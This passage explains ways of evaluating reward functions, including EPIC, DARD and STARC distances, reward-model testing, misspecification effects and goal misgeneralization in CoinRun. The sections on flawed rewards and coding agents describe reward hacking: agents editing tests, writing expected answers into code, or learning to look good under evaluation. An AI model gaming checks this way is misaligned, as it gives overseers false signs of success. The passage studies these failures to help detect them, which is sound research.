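Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the episode starts, which the policy does not control, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, but it shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Because −Φ(s₀) depends on the starting state, Muslimani and colleagues prove that their coefficient is unaffected by shaping only if the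 two episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, when any policy is possible, two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An imperfect reward will therefore be wrong about some pair of policies, and the useful question is how much harm that could do.

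### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the first method to compare two reward functions without training an agent. It removes shaping from both functions and then measures how closely the results correlate.

Take a robot that is either in the mailroom or at a desk, and can stay or change rooms at every step. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0.5. Here are three possible rewards:

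| Move | A: pays on arrival | B: pays on return | C: pays for being at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the mailroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mailroom to desk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Desk to mailroom | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Reward B is A with shaping, although the two look very different. The shaping uses a potential of −8 at the desk and 0 in the mailroom. With γ at 0.5, 8 points received one step later are worth the same as 4 points now, and the 4 points for waiting at the desk make up for any further delay. Both rewards lead the robot to go back and forth with parcels. Reward C differs from A in only one entry, yet leads the robot to go to the desk and stay there.

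EPIC puts each reward into a standard form, which Gleave and colleagues call canonical:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E means the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving the new state, then subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and γ times the average reward overall. Raising a state's potential changes these averages by just enough to cancel its effect on the reward.

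Counting staying put as a move, the average reward under A is 2 for moves that start in the mailroom, 0 for moves that start at the desk, and 1 overall. The canonical value of going from the mailroom to the desk is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Under B, the averages are 0, 6 and 3, so the canonical value is 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 0 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the same as under A. In the order of the table, the four canonical values are −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for both A and B, and −2, 2, −2 and 2 for C.

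The distance between two rewards comes from the correlation ρ of their canonical values:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A and B have a distance of 0, while A and C have a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53. The same calculation on the original numbers would give 0.87 for A and B and 0.46 for A and C, so C would wrongly appear closer to A than B does.

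Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the overall size of the reward. K is large when the steps used for the comparison rarely include those the best policies take. With γ at 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so the bound is reassuring only when D is very small.

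EPIC can reveal differences that watching a trained agent would miss. In one grid world, two rewards lead an agent along the same path beside a cliff as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward makes it take a safer row and the other doesn't. EPIC measured a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards, while a test without slipping might have found no difference.

The result depends on which steps go into the comparison. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a task in which an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. The distance was only 0.017 with steps from an agent that moved at random and almost zero with an expert's steps, because neither agent visited the spot often. Mixing the two sets of steps raised the distance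 to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage performed much worse than agents trained on the true reward, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2. A tester should therefore combine steps from several sources, including agents that reach unusual places.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC pairs states at random, so it compares rewards for moves that can't happen. This is harmless when a person has written the reward as a formula. But the reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns to score moves from human judgements. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward model has not been trained on such moves, so its scores for them are close to meaningless.

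The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a simulator or a learned model of the environment to choose next states that could plausibly follow. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, agents trained on one learned reward averaged 82.3 points and agents trained on another averaged 32.8. Using steps from random movement, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better). However, DARD relies on the environment behaving the same way after training. It also works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then outweigh the real differences.

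Skalse and colleagues found further faults in both DARD and EPIC. DARD was published without a proof that a small distance limits regret, and impossible moves can still affect its result. EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, if a robot pushes a door that opens half the time, one reward might give 10 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, while another gives 5 for every push. Every policy has the same expected reward under both, but EPIC assigns them a positive distance.

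Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances that removes this kind of difference as well as shaping. One version picks any fixed policy, such as moving at random, and uses the value V(s) that this policy would earn from each state:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

This time the average covers only the next states S′ that could follow the action. STARC then divides each result by its overall size, so that scaling has no effect, and measures the distance between the two. In the mailroom and desk example, the robot can make every move and each move has only one possible outcome, so EPIC, DARD and this version of STARC all start from the same standard values.

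STARC has the strongest guarantee of the three. If the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss under the first reward obeys

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

J₁ is a policy's expected return under the first reward, d is the distance and U is a constant. The bound limits the loss as a share of the range from the worst policy to the best, which is more informative than EPIC's bound in terms of the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues also prove the reverse, that a large distance means some choice of policies loses a lot. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

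In larger tasks the distance is hard to estimate. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in the robot-arm task, using a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates ranked the other rewards correctly, from 1.26 for one with a second, false target to 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that, on a scale from 0 to 1, almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5. On that scale, the estimate for the shaped copy is 0.45. An engineer could use such estimates to choose between several candidates, but not to approve a single one. Estimation is even harder when few steps are available, a problem *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*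 (2025) addresses.

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward function to compare with, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models produced by different methods, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. That holds only if the methods make independent mistakes. Models trained on the same careless judgements could agree closely and all be wrong. For most engineers, an expert's ranking of episodes is a more realistic standard.

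### Explaining and testing a reward model

A reward model is as hard to read as a policy, but engineers can apply the same explanation methods to it. Suppose the robot's reward model gives 9.6 points to a camera picture of a parcel on the correct desk. Blurring the parcel lowers the score to 9.5, while blurring the desk's nameplate lowers it to 0.4. The model apparently rewards the robot for reaching the correct desk, with or without a parcel. To check this, engineers could remove the parcel and run the model again.

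An explanation of a reward model is easier to judge than an explanation of a policy because a reward should depend on results. For example, most people can describe a successful delivery even if they can't explain how to drive there.

There is little evidence on how well explaining a reward model shows whether it matches the intended objective. Gleave and colleagues mention the approach only in passing, citing Michaud, Gleave and Russell's paper on understanding learned reward functions. They add that an explanation of one reward model might give some assurance about others a short EPIC distance away. Saliency maps have the same faults when applied to reward models, so a plausible map still needs to be tested with an intervention.

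Most developers check a reward model by its accuracy on judgements they kept out of training. Skalse and colleagues object that a good result guarantees accuracy only on similar data. Training an agent on the reward changes the data, because the agent learns to do whatever the model scores highly.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward model is right about every step except setting a delivered parcel down again, where it predicts 10 points instead of 0. If such steps make up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps, the average error is only 0.001 points. But a robot trained on this model will repeat that step. Its predicted return is about 411 points, while its true return is 8.2, for one delivery.

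The same construction works for any level of accuracy short of perfection. An error of size M on a share δ of the recorded steps adds only δM to the average, and δ can be as small as one likes. A guarantee does exist if the data cover everything. If every possible step makes up at least a share δ of the data, then an average error of ε means that no single step is wrong by more than ε/δ. The return of any policy is then wrong by at most ε/(δ(1 − γ)), and an agent that picks its policy by the model loses at most twice that:

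loss ≤ 2ε / (δ(1 − γ))

With δ at one in 10,000 and γ at 0.99, keeping the loss below 1 point requires an average error below 0.0000005. With camera images, most possible inputs never appear in the data, so δ is zero and the formula puts no limit on the loss.

An error that is small on every step can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little credit for progress towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and 0.6 for each step with a parcel on board, and a round trip takes 40 steps, half of them loaded. Delivering parcels then earns (10 + 20 × 0.6)/40, or 0.55 points per step, which is less than the 0.6 the robot would earn by driving around forever with the same parcel.

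Muslimani and colleagues propose training reward models to maximise a smooth version of their coefficient. In three simulated tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained in the usual way, and in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* they captured different driving styles more distinctly. Because training aims for a high coefficient, a high value on the training pairs is no longer a test of such a model. The expert has to rank new episodes, preferably from the agent trained with that reward model, since these will include whatever the agent has learned to exploit.

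### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

A reward that works with one agent may fail with a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Each task also had a true reward, which the researchers used only for scoring. They trained agents with networks of different sizes, and in some tests varied the length of training or the quality of the agent's observations.

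In the paper, five of the nine flawed rewards led to agents with a low true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. One flawed reward was for cars joining a motorway, where the aim was to keep journeys short but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road. If nine cars travel at 20 metres per second while one merges at 10, the average is 19. If the tenth car stops and never finishes its journey while the others speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5.

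Pan and colleagues describe three ways a reward can be flawed. It can give the right things the wrong weights, measure the wrong thing (such as speed instead of journey time), or measure the right thing in too few places. Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights led to a low true reward, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong thing. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that designers should worry at least as much about what they measure as about the exact weights.

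In most cases the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, yet agents still exploited the difference. Tests that rely on typical behaviour can miss this problem, because the harm comes from the unusual episodes that a capable agent finds. A reward that passed inspection with a weaker agent therefore needs to be checked again before it is used to train a stronger one.

These experiments are from 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards, but the same problem now affects language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in their training. At first, a high score goes with real quality. Later, the model produces outputs unlike those the reward was built for, and superficial features dominate the score. The survey notes that this failure rarely looks like a collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation.

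### Rewards for coding agents

Ranking episodes also works for language-model agents, because a misspecified reward puts some of their attempts in the wrong order. The usual check on a coding task tests only the reference solution and the original code, so it ranks a single pair. A more demanding check would also include attempts that cheat. Suppose an agent earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and an expert ranks four attempts as follows.

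| Attempt | Expert's rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes part of it and reports what is missing | 2 | 0 |
| Writes the expected answers into the program | 3 | 1 |
| Edits the tests | 4 | 1 |

The reward ranks one of the six pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and the other three are ties. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is therefore (1 − 2)/√(6 × 3), or −0.24. If the developers stop the agent from changing the tests, so that the last attempt earns 0, the coefficient rises to 0.41. It stays below 1 because the program full of copied answers still scores higher than the honest partial repair. If the list had included only the first two attempts, the coefficient would have been 1 even without this change.

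Developers could make such lists from attempts that agents have already made, including those with the edited test files and grader faults reported for coding agents. The quality of the ranking depends on the judgment of the person who makes it. If a model has learned to make bad work look good, an expert who reads quickly may rank the attempts as wrongly as the reward function does.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

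A reward function can pass all of these tests and still produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was the intended goal. An expert would rank episodes the same way this reward does, and any measure of distance between it and the intended reward would be zero. The agent still learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

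Another reward function, based on reaching the end of the level, would have given the same score to every successful training run. The agent could not have learned from those levels which of the two rewards its designers intended, however long it trained. EPIC would also show no difference between the two rewards if it were computed using only steps from those levels.

An agent's score in new levels can also wrongly suggest partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels where the coin was placed at random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it went straight past coins that weren't on its way. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident.

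Agents made the same kind of error in other games. In one, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was always sensible. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In this case, the designers' reward doesn't settle which choice is right, because nobody had decided whether the colour or the shape mattered.

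Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts of the CoinRun agent, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, had learned different wrong goals. An explanation based on the agent's estimates of future reward could therefore point to a different goal from the one behind its actions.

A better test is to list other goals that would have earned the same reward in training, then build situations where those goals lead to different behaviour. The agent can also be trained on these situations. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins at random within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.
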